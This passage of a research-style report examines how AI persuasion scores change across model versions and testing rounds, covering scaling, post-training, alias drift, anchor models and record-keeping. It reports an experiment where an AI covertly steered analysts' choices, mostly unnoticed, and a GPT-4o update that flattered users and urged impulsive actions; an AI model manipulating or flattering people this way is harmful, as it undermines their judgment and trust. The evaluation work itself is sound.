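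Linch compares the result with OpenAI's test, in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the same forum. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the two figures are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Linch takes this gap as a sign that ordinary tests don't bring out the model's full ability.

The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI ranked individual arguments, whereas the Reddit figure ranks accounts against users. Most people write some good replies and some bad ones, so their averages vary less than individual replies do. An account whose replies were always at the 78th percentile could therefore rank much higher among users. The 98th-percentile figure is also a second-hand report from an abandoned study, so it isn't suitable as a benchmark score.

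The experiment does add evidence that a model can change the minds of people who don't know they are in a study, so politeness towards researchers can't explain the result. It provides less evidence about whether a model can get people's attention, because people who post on ChangeMyView have already asked for counterarguments.

Attention is also a smaller obstacle when people open a chatbot themselves. Anthropic tested this with 50 professional analysts who used its Claude Code software to evaluate an advice programme for farmers, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report. The analysts made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers secretly tossed a coin to decide which option the AI would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the AI had no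 influence. Among those who already had a preference, 60% switched when the AI argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

Many of the analysts didn't seem to notice. 77% used the AI's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% openly acknowledged it. These effects are much larger than those in the political experiments, but a choice between two defensible statistical methods is presumably easier to influence than a political opinion, and Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the AI's preferences. On the final decision, whether to expand the programme, 54% supported expansion when the AI recommended it and 36% when it advised against it. With 50 people in total, that gap could easily be due to chance.

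An average effect can also hide rare but serious successes. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about persuading people to commit crimes, where even a low success rate would matter. If a model could convince one person in a thousand, an experiment with 1,000 participants would have a 37% chance of recording no successes, but the same model would convince about 1,000 people in an audience of a million. Participants in paid surveys may also be less vulnerable than the people a real manipulator would target.

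Most experiments also give the model a single conversation, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day might hear the same view for months. A score from one conversation can't show whether people would be persuaded more by repetition or would learn to discount the chatbot's opinions.

### Testing whether scores predict influence

The arguments on both sides mostly concern the size of the effect. A benchmark could overstate every model's influence and still rank the models correctly. If two releases reach the same people and get the same number of replies, the one with twice the benchmark score should persuade twice as many people. The ranking would fail if one release were better at something the benchmark leaves out, such as writing a first message that people answer.

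A campaign that texts voters could test this by randomly assigning each voter to one of the models and surveying the voters afterwards. Comparing everyone who received a text would be impractical, because a 2-point gap among the 1.2% who reply is only about 0.02 points among all recipients. Detecting a gap that small would take about 70 million voters per model by the usual sample-size formula.

The experiment would be far more efficient if it assigned the model only after a voter replied to a standard first text. The same formula then puts the required sample at 9,800 voters per model, so 35,000 conversations would be enough to compare three models if every voter answered the survey. Many wouldn't, and this design can't measure which model writes the better opening text. It would still show whether the model that scores higher in paid experiments also persuades more of the people who chose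 to reply.

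## Why a result for one model version may not hold for the next

Even a score that predicts influence well describes only the version that testers used. In the third of their UK studies, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, dated August 2024 and March 2025. They randomly assigned participants to the versions, and both versions argued about the same issues, with the same prompts, during the same weeks. The difference between the scores must therefore come from the models or from chance.

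The August version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points, the least of the four models in the study, and the March version moved it by 11.76 points, the most. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 fell in between. The researchers report a 3.5-point gap between the two GPT-4o versions across all conversations, including those in which a second model picked the most persuasive of several replies. Without those conversations, the gap was 3.15 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.0).

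The August version was also tested in the first two studies, where it scored 8.43 and 8.45. Its score stayed almost the same for five months, while a newer model with the same name scored over 3 points higher.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two GPT-4o versions to post-training, because they assume that both used the same amount of computing power before that stage. This is plausible, but GPT-4o's true scale is unknown, so they relied on an outside estimate. Their first study contains a smaller example without this problem. Alibaba released its open model Qwen1.5-72B both with and without post-training, and the researchers gave the second version their own chat training. Alibaba's post-trained version moved opinion by 8.68 points and the researchers' by 6.26. Both share the same initial training, and the difference is about three times its standard error, so post-training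 is almost certainly the cause.

### How much model size matters

The researchers gave ten open models the same chat training, on 100,000 example conversations, to measure the effect of scale separately. They measured scale as the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. The table shows this number as a multiple of the smallest model's, along with each model's effect in the first study.

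| Model | Computing power | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.2 points |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 4 | 1.7 points |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8 | 3.1 points |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 23 | 5.4 points |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 47 | 4.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 5.2 points |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 107 | 7.4 points |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 180 | 6.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 875 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5,060 | 8.7 points |

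They then fitted a line of the form

effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

where *b* is the gain from ten times as much computing power. For the models with the same chat training, *b* was 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). A curve predicted these models' effects slightly better than the straight line, though not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. The constant gain per tenfold increase is therefore an approximation.

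Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the slope *b* was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which doesn't rule out a gain as large as the one among the open models. But in a direct comparison, the developers' models had a flatter slope, by 1.39 points (0.11 to 2.72). In the second study, for example, GPT-3.5 and the August version of GPT-4o both scored 8.45, although GPT-4o's estimated computing power is about 15 times as large. Errors in such estimates would also flatten the slope, so the true effect of scale among these models may be larger than 0.32.

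With both groups of models combined, the slope is 1.59, so the line predicts a gain of about 1.6 points from ten times the computing power of current frontier models and 3.2 points from a hundred times. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the 3.5-point gap between the GPT-4o versions is larger than either. However, they fitted the line without the conversations in which a second model picked the replies, so the fairer comparison is with 3.15 points, which is about the gain the line predicts from a hundredfold increase. This comparison is rough, because the predicted gain ranges from 2.1 to 4.3 points across the interval for the slope.

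Size may matter even less when people read a single text. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 US adults, who each saw at most one message of 150 to 250 words. The two most advanced models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than the far smaller Qwen1.5-7B.

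A prediction for larger models depends heavily on the choice of curve. The researchers had planned to use a logarithmic curve, which implies a gain of 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. They later tried curves that level off, and the best of these fitted slightly better. It predicts a gain of less than 1 point when a model grows from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion, about a third of the gain the logarithmic curve predicts. Within the range tested, the data barely distinguish the two curves. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the levelling curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one.

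Larger models seem to have done better in this experiment mainly because they more reliably did the task. The researchers scored each message out of 3 for whether it was legible, addressed the assigned issue and argued for the assigned side. According to the fitted curve, models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody. The earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, reports that the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for this score. Message length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not significantly predict persuasiveness.

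The most advanced models already had a perfect task score, so a larger successor could not become more persuasive by staying on task better. The researchers caution that they did not plan this analysis in advance and that their design can't establish why larger models persuade better. The analysis also covers only fixed texts. In a conversation, a more capable model could also be more persuasive by answering objections or recalling more facts.

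### What a new version can change

#### Factual claims

The best-studied way a new version can change a model's persuasion score is by changing how many factual claims the model makes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the averages for their eight prompts and estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and its lead in persuasion over the August version was larger than with the other prompts. This is consistent with extra claims explaining part of the gap.

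But the relationship isn't stable enough to predict the next version's score. The table compares the August version of GPT-4o in the first study with all four models in the third, and shows effects as differences from the plain prompt.

| Prompt | Claims, first study | Effect, first study | Claims, third study | Effect, third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 8.0 | +2.7 | 21.8 | +2.8 |
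| Debate techniques | 3.9 | +1.1 | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Model's own choice | 3.4 | +0.9 | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Other people agree | 3.3 | +0.2 | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Stories | 2.2 | +0.8 | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Plain | 1.6 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Moral values | 1.0 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Listening first | 0.9 | −0.7 | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Compared with the plain prompt, the information prompt added about 6 claims and 2.7 points in the first study, and over 17 claims but only 2.8 points in the third. The gain per extra claim fell by more than half, possibly because people stop taking in claims after the first ten or so. The type of claim probably matters too. In the third study, models that pointed out that other people agree made nearly three times as many claims as models with the plain prompt but were slightly less persuasive.

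Other changes can raise a score with few extra claims. When a second model chose which replies the two open Llama models gave, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, but their scores rose by 2.3 points. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about a seventh of that gain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in scores across all their conditions, and 75% among models that developers had post-trained.

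Chen and colleagues may have found no clear benefit from citing sources partly because they rated how prominent the sources were instead of counting claims. Neither team randomly assigned the number of claims itself, which an experiment could do by giving a model a fixed number of facts to use in each conversation.

#### Length and tone

Newer versions may also write more. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' August experiment wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, and those in November wrote 757. Participants typed 68 words both times. The single-message study found no effect of length, but its messages were all fairly short, so it provides little evidence about the effect of an extra 140 words in a conversation.

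A change of tone could raise or lower a model's score without any change in what the model knows. The November conversations were rated from 1 to 5 on the chatbot's use of different tactics. Each extra point for urging the participant to act went with an opinion shift about 0.38 points larger on a five-point scale. Each extra point for challenging or rebutting the participant went with a shift 0.33 points smaller, and each extra point for hedging went with a shift 0.12 points smaller. If these tactics caused the differences, training a model to sound more cautious would also make it less persuasive. But participants' reactions could also have caused the tactics, because a chatbot has more to rebut when a participant resists.

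#### Willingness, reasoning and instructions

Changes in a model's willingness to persuade matter little on ordinary policy questions, where Chen and colleagues' chatbots carried out the task in every August conversation and all but one in November. On harmful topics, refusals can determine the score, and the reasoning setting can determine how often a model refuses, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues varied the reasoning setting, so their experiments don't show how it affects a model's ability to persuade people once it complies.

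A new default system prompt can change the score even if the model stays the same. In the third UK study, the best and worst prompts differed by 6.3 points, twice the gap between the two GPT-4o versions. Those prompts gave direct advice on how to persuade. A developer's default instructions usually cover things like safety or style, and would probably have a smaller effect. But an instruction to keep replies short could stop a model from making many claims, and one to present both sides could stop it from persuading at all.

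### Changes behind an unchanged name

An announced release with its own identifier is the easiest change to test, because testers can run the old and new versions side by side. An alias is harder to test, because the model behind it can change partway through an experiment. A company can also change its chatbot without changing the model, for example by adding web search, memory or a new system prompt. A test that calls the model directly would miss such a change, even though it affects what customers get.

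A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

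OpenAI routinely updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, though withdrawing an update, as it did in this incident, was unusual. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that the model had already had five major updates since its launch. A result for "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" from that period therefore needs a date so that readers can tell which version it describes.

OpenAI's account doesn't include a persuasion score, and it is hard to guess whether the update would have raised or lowered one. A model that urges people to act might persuade more, if the correlation in Chen and colleagues' data reflects a real effect. But a sycophantic model might give in when a participant disagrees, which would lower its score. The result could also depend on the participants, because such a model might be good at strengthening the views of people who already agree but bad at changing anyone's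 mind.

If an alias changes during an experiment, the testers get a mixture of the two versions:

measured score = (1 − *q*) × old version's score + *q* × new version's score

Here *q* is the share of participants who talked to the new version. If an alias had switched from the August to the March version of GPT-4o halfway through a study, the study would have measured about 10.2 points, which is wrong for both versions. Adding participants would narrow the confidence interval but not correct the error.

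The third UK study ran from 17 April to 9 May 2025, so it overlapped with the whole sycophancy episode. An alias that followed ChatGPT could have changed twice during the study, while a fixed snapshot would have been unaffected. Testers who have to use an alias can compare its results before and after any known update if they record the time of each conversation.

Drift is an unannounced change in how a model behaves under the same name, and there are few good measurements of it for persuasion. Kowal and colleagues compared three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they measured how often the model attempted harmful persuasion, not how well it persuaded people. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues set out to test the same model name repeatedly over time.

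The UK data contain one unexplained shift, in the accuracy of GPT-4.5's claims. With the information prompt, 56% of its claims were accurate in the second study and 72% in the third, which began a week after the second ended. With other prompts, accuracy rose from 70% to 82%. GPT-4.5's persuasive effect was 11.4 points in the second study and 10.5 in the third, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy may have risen because OpenAI changed the model, because the fact-checker found different web pages, or because the two sets of conversations differed in some other way.

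### Which findings carry over to new versions

In the UK studies, conversation was more persuasive than a fixed text by similar amounts for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, although the two models were tested on different sets of issues. This is moderately good evidence that the next version will also be more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed text, at least when the effect is measured the same day. But both models came from OpenAI, and the same team ran both tests.

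*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Chen and colleagues list GPT-4o among the models in that research, so the conflicting results may come from the type of interaction, the issues or the number of participants rather than from a difference between models. A tester who changes both the format and the model therefore has less reason to expect the same advantage.

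Giving the model personal information about participants also added little to its persuasiveness in all three UK studies, with estimates from −0.2 to 0.9 points. These studies covered many models and several ways of using the information, so they are fairly strong evidence that a short profile would add little to the next version's score too.

A model's rank is less likely to hold for its next version. The August version of GPT-4o ranked below Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, but the March version beat both. The March version's lead is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from one pair of versions, and most updates may change much less.

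Chen and colleagues' two experiments provide some evidence that companies' ranks are more stable than the GPT-4o case suggests. Anthropic's model ranked first and xAI's last in both August and November, although three of the four companies had switched to newer models. If the order were random each time, the same two companies would come first and last again about one time in twelve. Companies may also keep using similar post-training methods, which would help keep their ranks stable. It would still be risky to assume, without testing, that the next Claude model will rank first.

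The best prompt seemed fairly stable within the UK studies. The information prompt came first in three of the four sets of conversations, and in the fourth it trailed the debate prompt by 0.6 points, a gap that could be due to chance. But the information prompt sharply lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so testers should include the plain prompt in every test of a new version, even if another prompt did best in every earlier comparison.

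## Comparing two rounds of testing

Developers usually test a new version months after the old one, so the difference between the two scores reflects any changes in the test as well as the change in the model. Chen and colleagues' August and November experiments show how much can shift in three months, even though the same team used the same recruitment website and two issues.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 |
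|---|---|---|
| Average age | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Initial support for the tuition policy (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.62 |
| Initial support for a higher minimum wage (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.07 |
| Side the chatbot argued on the minimum wage | against an increase | against the participant's view |
| Control group on the minimum wage | video or blank page | video |
| Final answers missing in the chatbot groups | 1.4% to 2.0% | 2.7% to 3.2% |
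| Median words per conversation from Grok 4 | 648 | 579 |

### What can change besides the model

The most obvious difference between two rounds is who takes part. Testers can recruit to the same quotas for age, party and initial opinion in each round, or reweight the results afterwards. Neither method corrects for traits that nobody recorded, such as familiarity with AI. Someone who has used chatbots for another year may trust them more, or may recognise patterns in their writing and discount what they write. Testers should therefore ask in every round how often participants use chatbots and whether they have taken part in a persuasion study before.

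Opinions on the issues also change with the news. The table can't show whether that happened here, because the November survey didn't allow neutral answers to the initial question. People who would have chosen the midpoint had to pick a side, which could shift the average even if nobody's opinion had changed. Testers should keep the answer options the same in each round and publish how many people chose each one.

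Some wording will eventually have to change. The minimum wage statement gives the current rate as $7.25, which would become false if Congress raised it. In the first round with a new wording, testers can show the old version to a random half of participants and the new version to the rest, then compare the two halves' results to see how much the wording matters. The same method works for changes to the model's instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le kept those the same in both rounds, except for which side the model was told to argue.

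A new group of human persuaders changes any score that compares a model with people. Testers can avoid this by storing an advertisement and showing it again in the next round. If the researchers had shown August's tuition advertisement again in November, they could have checked whether the new participants were easier or harder to persuade. A stored video remains available, although its arguments may become dated.

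In automatic tests, the judge and the persuadee should be fixed model snapshots. If testers have to replace the judge, they can have the new one rescore stored transcripts from the earlier round to see how much the replacement shifts the scores. A new persuadee would have given different replies, so testers can't reuse the stored transcripts and have to run the old persuaders against it again.

Test code can stop working, or the materials it needs can disappear. For Mislead Debate, Dementaviciute and colleagues used three of the original four question sets because the fourth wasn't publicly available outside the original code. Testers should archive the code together with its data, software versions and random seed (the number that determines which items the program draws). Before a new round, they can rerun some old items on an open model to check that its scores haven't changed.

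### Reweighting an earlier result

Reweighting estimates what an earlier experiment would have found with participants like those in the new one. This is how Chen and colleagues reduced the effect of their earlier minimum wage advertisement from 9.7 to 5.9 points. They used a Hájek-style estimator, which generally works like this:

1. Put the participants from both experiments into one dataset, with the characteristics that both surveys recorded.
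2. Use those characteristics to estimate the probability, *p*, that each person belongs to the new sample.
3. Give each person in the old sample a weight of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that people who resemble the new participants count for more.
4. Calculate the weighted average outcome among people who saw the advertisement: multiply each outcome by the person's weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. Do the same for the control group.
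5. Subtract the control group's average from the advertisement group's average.

Suppose the old sample was half Democrats and half Republicans, and an advertisement moved Democrats by 5 points and Republicans by 14, for an average effect of 9.5 points. If the new sample is 70% Democrats, each Democrat in the old sample gets a weight of 1.4 and each Republican a weight of 0.6. The reweighted effect is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 14, or 7.7 points.

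Chen and colleagues matched the samples on ten characteristics: age, sex, race, party, ideology, presidential vote and opinions on four other policies. They didn't match them on initial opinion of the minimum wage, which probably matters most for this advertisement.

The fall from 9.7 to 5.9 is also surprisingly large. The two samples were fairly similar, with average ages of 41.0 and 39.7, and 57% and 62% women. Such small differences could remove two fifths of the effect only if the advertisement worked very differently on different people, or if a few people with large weights dominated the result. The standard error fell from 1.6 to 0.8 points, although uneven weights normally make an estimate less precise, so the two estimates may differ in more than the weights. Testers who reweight a result should also publish the original estimate and the largest weights.

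### Linking two rounds with an anchor model

An anchor model is a model that testers run unchanged in both rounds. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something about the test must have changed, even if nobody knows what. Testers can remove that change by comparing each model with the anchor in its own round:

linked gain = (new model − anchor in round 2) − (old model − anchor in round 1)

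Grok 4 is the only model in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, so it can serve as a common reference for comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers didn't link their rounds this way, but the calculation here uses their published persuasion effects on the topic of the minimum wage, given below in percentage points with standard errors in brackets.

| | August | November |
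|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 (1.2) | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 16.7 (1.4) |
| Grok 4 | 12.7 (1.1) | 10.7 (1.4) |
| **Claude's lead over Grok 4** | **3.2** | **6.0** |

The raw gain from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16.7 − 15.9, or 0.8 points. The linked gain is 6.0 − 3.2, or 2.8 points. It is larger because the formula adds the 2.0 points by which Grok 4's score fell, on the assumption that the November test was harder.

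If the errors in the four scores were independent, the standard error of the linked gain would be √(1.2² + 1.1² + 1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from −2.2 to 7.8, so the data don't establish that the newer Claude was more persuasive.

The true standard error is probably smaller than 2.6 points, because the two models in each round share a control group. The control group's error cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, but the calculation above counts it in both scores. If answers varied equally in every group, the standard error would be about 1.9 points and the interval would run from −1.0 to 6.6, which still includes zero.

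The estimate also differs between the prompts. In conversations where the chatbot argued against the increase, the linked gain is 4.3 points with the information prompt and 0.1 with the plain prompt. Each figure has a standard error of up to 3 points, so this difference could be due to chance too.

### Differences or ratios

Testers can also link rounds with ratios:

linked ratio = (new model ÷ anchor in round 2) ÷ (old model ÷ anchor in round 1)

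Claude's effect was 1.25 times Grok's in August and 1.56 times Grok's in November. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives a linked ratio of about 1.25, so the newer Claude would have scored 25% more than the older one in August, or 19.8 points instead of 15.9. The difference formula gives 18.7 points. The ratio is no more conclusive than the difference, since its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.85 to 1.8.

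The difference formula assumes that the change in the test shifted every model's effect by the same number of points, which could happen if participants were more polite. The ratio assumes that the change multiplied every effect by the same number, which could happen if fewer participants were open to persuasion.

Two anchors of different strength would help testers choose between the ratio and the difference. If the stronger anchor fell from 16 to 12 points and the weaker one from 8 to 6, both would have lost a quarter of their effect, which supports the ratio. If both had lost 3 points, the difference would fit better. With only one anchor, it makes sense to publish both results, unless the anchor's effect is so close to zero that the ratio is too unstable to use.

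### What an anchor can't correct

Using an anchor model to link the two rounds works only if the change in the test affects the anchor and the other models equally. Between the rounds, Chen and colleagues changed how they assigned sides, which could have changed Claude's lead over Grok even if both models had stayed the same.

The score counts people who end up on the chatbot's side, so August participants who already opposed the higher minimum wage couldn't add to it. In November, every participant initially disagreed with the chatbot. If 20% of the August participants already opposed the increase, Claude's 3.2-point lead across all participants would correspond to a 4.0-point lead among the other 80%, and the linked gain would shrink from 2.8 to 2.0 points.

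The problem is worse for the tuition policy. When the chatbots argued for it, Claude's lead over Grok was 3.6 points in August and 12.3 in November. The linked gain of 8.7 points, with a standard error of at most 3.7, looks like clear progress, but the August conversations included people who already supported the policy. If they made up 40% of the sample, Claude's August lead among the rest would have been 6.0 points. The linked gain would then be only 6.3 points, with a standard error of up to 4.5, and could be due to chance. The researchers could check this by recalculating the August effects using only people who initially disagreed with the chatbot.

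An anchor from another company also can't correct for changes that affect only one company's models. If millions of people had become used to Claude's style between the rounds, Claude might have become less persuasive while Grok did not.

The link also assumes that the anchor model didn't change between rounds. Chen and colleagues call it "Grok 4" in both rounds but don't give the exact identifiers they used. Its median output per conversation fell by 69 words, although its prompts were the same apart from the side it argued. The new sides and participants may explain the drop, but so could a new version of the model.

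The dates are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues report that they ran the second experiment in early November 2025, but Google didn't release Gemini 3 until 18 November. The survey may have started or continued later than they state, or they may have added Gemini partway through. The first seems more likely, because the four models had almost equal numbers of participants (1,206 to 1,251), as expected if the survey assigned all four from the start. The appendix gives only the month. With exact model identifiers and a date for each conversation, readers could rule out a change of version during the experiment.

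### When a developer withdraws a model

According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, the company retired grok-4-0709, its dated snapshot of Grok 4, on 15 May 2026. Requests that use the old identifier still work, but a newer model, Grok 4.3, answers them with low reasoning effort. A tester who reran last year's code would get no error message and might mistake Grok 4.3's score for the anchor model's. Requests for Grok-3, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested, now go to Grok 4.3 with reasoning off.

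Anthropic's service returns an error when testers request a retired model, so they will notice that it is gone. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 15 June 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4 and 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 13 or 14 months after the date in each model's identifier. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models prevents researchers from using them in comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has not set a date.

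Model retirement also limits which results others can check. Anthropic has retired all three Claude models that Bozdag and colleagues used to compare simulated persuadees with people. It guarantees access to Claude Haiku 4.5, which Dementaviciute and colleagues used as their second judge and persuadee, only until 15 October 2026.

The settings used in an earlier test may no longer be available, even if the model is. Anthropic's interface version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Repeating an earlier test at temperature 0 would therefore require an older version of the interface as well as the older model.

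Another company may keep a model available after its developer withdraws it. According to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, Oracle's cloud service would withdraw Grok 4 on 15 August 2026, three months after xAI did. Testers who switch to another host need to check that it runs the same version and doesn't add its own filters or instructions. They should also check whether the host runs the model itself or passes requests to the developer, who may redirect them to a newer model.

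Before a developer retires an anchor model, testers can run it alongside its replacement in one last round. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, which is enough time for an online survey if the money and questions are ready. Later rounds can use the replacement as their anchor, although each change of anchor adds some error.

To catch unannounced changes to the anchor model, testers can save a few dozen of its replies and resend the same requests at the start of each round. Replies vary by chance, so testers have to compare features such as average length and refusal rate instead of exact wording. They should also record the model name that the service returns with each reply.

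### Other ways to link rounds

The most reliable way to compare the old and new models is to test them together, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the two versions of GPT-4o. Participants, issues and wording are then the same for both. Either this method or using an anchor requires two groups of participants in the new round, so testing the models together need not cost more. The table shows the standard error of the estimated gain if each group's average has a standard error of 1.4 points.

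| Method | Groups in the new round | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models together | 2 | 2.0 points |
| One anchor | 2 | 2.8 points |
| Two anchors | 3 | 2.4 points |
| Four anchors | 5 | 2.2 points |

If the old model is still available, testers should rerun it. An anchor is more useful when the developer has withdrawn the old model or when testers want to compare a new model with many old ones.

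Using several anchors also makes it easier to spot one that has changed. If three anchors score about the same as before and a fourth gains 5 points, the developer may have replaced the fourth. One anchor alone wouldn't show whether the model or the test had changed.

No developer can withdraw an open anchor that testers have stored. But many open models are much less persuasive than the latest commercial models, and a weak anchor may not respond to a change in the test as a strong one would. Llama-3.1-405B is a better choice than most, because it did about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the first UK study. Its size makes it expensive to run, so testers could also use a smaller model they can afford to test in every round. They also need to store the software and settings used to run the models, since these can affect the replies.

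Testers can also keep some issues from the earlier round, add new ones, and compare the rounds on the shared issues alone, so that a change in the mix of issues isn't mistaken for a change in the model. This doesn't correct for changes in participants, or for a shared issue that has become more divisive, so it works best with an anchor.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, can link rounds whose items differ in difficulty. They estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks of general capability, with each benchmark playing the part of an item. A common version of the formula is

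expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−slope × (ability − difficulty)</sup>)

The slope measures how sharply an item separates weaker models from stronger ones. Some models have to take both tests so that the formula can distinguish a harder test from a weaker group of models.

The item-response formula can give a different answer from the difference formula, as an invented example shows. In round 1, the anchor succeeds in 50% of conversations and the old model in 70%. In round 2, which is easier, the anchor succeeds in 80% and the new model in 95%. The models lead the anchor by 20 and 15 points, so the difference formula puts the new model 5 points below the old one. But a 15-point lead is harder to achieve when the anchor is at 80% than when it is at 50%, because there is less room to improve. If every item has the same slope, the item-response formula predicts that the new model would have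 succeeded in about 83% of the round 1 conversations, 13 points more than the old model.

This method suits tests with many separate items and a clear success or failure, such as MakeMeSay. It is less suitable for combining different kinds of persuasion test, because the basic version assumes that one ability explains every result. Dementaviciute and colleagues' methods agreed only weakly, which gives that assumption little support. A combined index would still produce a tidy ranking, but one that depended heavily on which tests were included. It would be safer to link rounds of the same task and publish a separate scale for each task.

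### Leaked test items

If test items are public, a later model's training data may include them. The model's score can then rise without any general improvement in persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues took items from public collections such as TruthfulQA, and their code will also be public. Public items and code let others repeat the comparison, but developers could also train on them, deliberately or not.

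Leaked rules may distort the results more than leaked topics. Arguments about the minimum wage are already widely available online, so seeing the issue in advance probably helps a model very little. But a model that had learned how MakeMePay works could ask for a large sum immediately, because the game, unlike a real attempt to get money from someone, ends at the first donation.

Testers can measure the advantage by keeping some items private and using an anchor that developers trained before the other items became public:

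advantage from leaked items = (new model − anchor on public items) − (new model − anchor on private items)

If the new model leads the anchor by 20 points on public items and by 10 on private ones, prior exposure may account for 10 points of the public lead. The two sets of items should be otherwise similar, or the difference could come from their content. Sending private items to the developer's own servers soon exposes them, unless the developer agrees not to train on them. Writing new private items for each round reduces that risk, and the anchor's scores show whether the new items are harder than the old ones.

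### What testers need to record

Many published scores lack the details needed for a later round of testing. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* lists MakeMeSay results for seven models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 highest at 60% each. By spring 2026, the table hadn't been updated for 13 months. Three of its models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B) also appear in Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison, so researchers could in principle use them to link the two sets of results.

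But TakeOverBench doesn't name the persuadee, the judge or the version of the code, so a later tester can't tell whether the shared models were tested under the same conditions. It doesn't give the number of games either. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 games per model. With 20 games, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

For a later round to build on a result, testers should publish:

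- **Models:** the exact identifier they requested and the one the service returned, the host, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the temperature, any length limits and any tools such as web search. For open models, they should add the weights file and the software that ran it.
- **Dates:** the date and time of every conversation.
- **Participants:** where they came from, who was excluded and why, their age, sex, education and party, how often they use chatbots, and whether they have taken part in similar studies.
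- **Opinions:** the exact questions and answer options, and the number of people who gave each initial answer.
- **Task:** the full prompts, the issues, the rule for choosing the model's side, and the limits on time or turns.
- **Comparison groups:** what the control group did, and the stored video, text or instructions for any human comparison.
- **Automatic parts:** the identifiers, prompts and settings of the judge and persuadee, the code with its software versions, and the random seed.
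- **Missing results:** the number of refusals, empty replies and dropouts for each model, and how the score treats them.
- **Results:** each person's answers and conversation with identifying details removed, the scoring formula, and a standard error for each gap between models.
- **Links to other rounds:** the anchors, the issues or items that both rounds used, and the date when any of them became public.

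The individual answers are the most useful item on this list. A later tester can use them to calculate a new score, match the participants in both rounds or select people who started with the same opinion. Summary tables rarely allow this, and they can contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues' appendix gives the overall median length of the chatbots' side of the November conversations as 614 words, the same as in August, but the article gives 757. One of the two November figures must be wrong, and anyone with the transcripts could find out which.

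## What the published results from 2024 to 2026 show about change over time

The main published results suggest that language models' persuasiveness rose steeply from 2024 to 2026, though part of the apparent rise may come from differences between the tests. In 2024, models roughly matched ordinary writers, and by 2026 they were beating champion debaters. Different teams produced these results, using different formats and comparing the models with different groups of people.

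### Three generations of Claude

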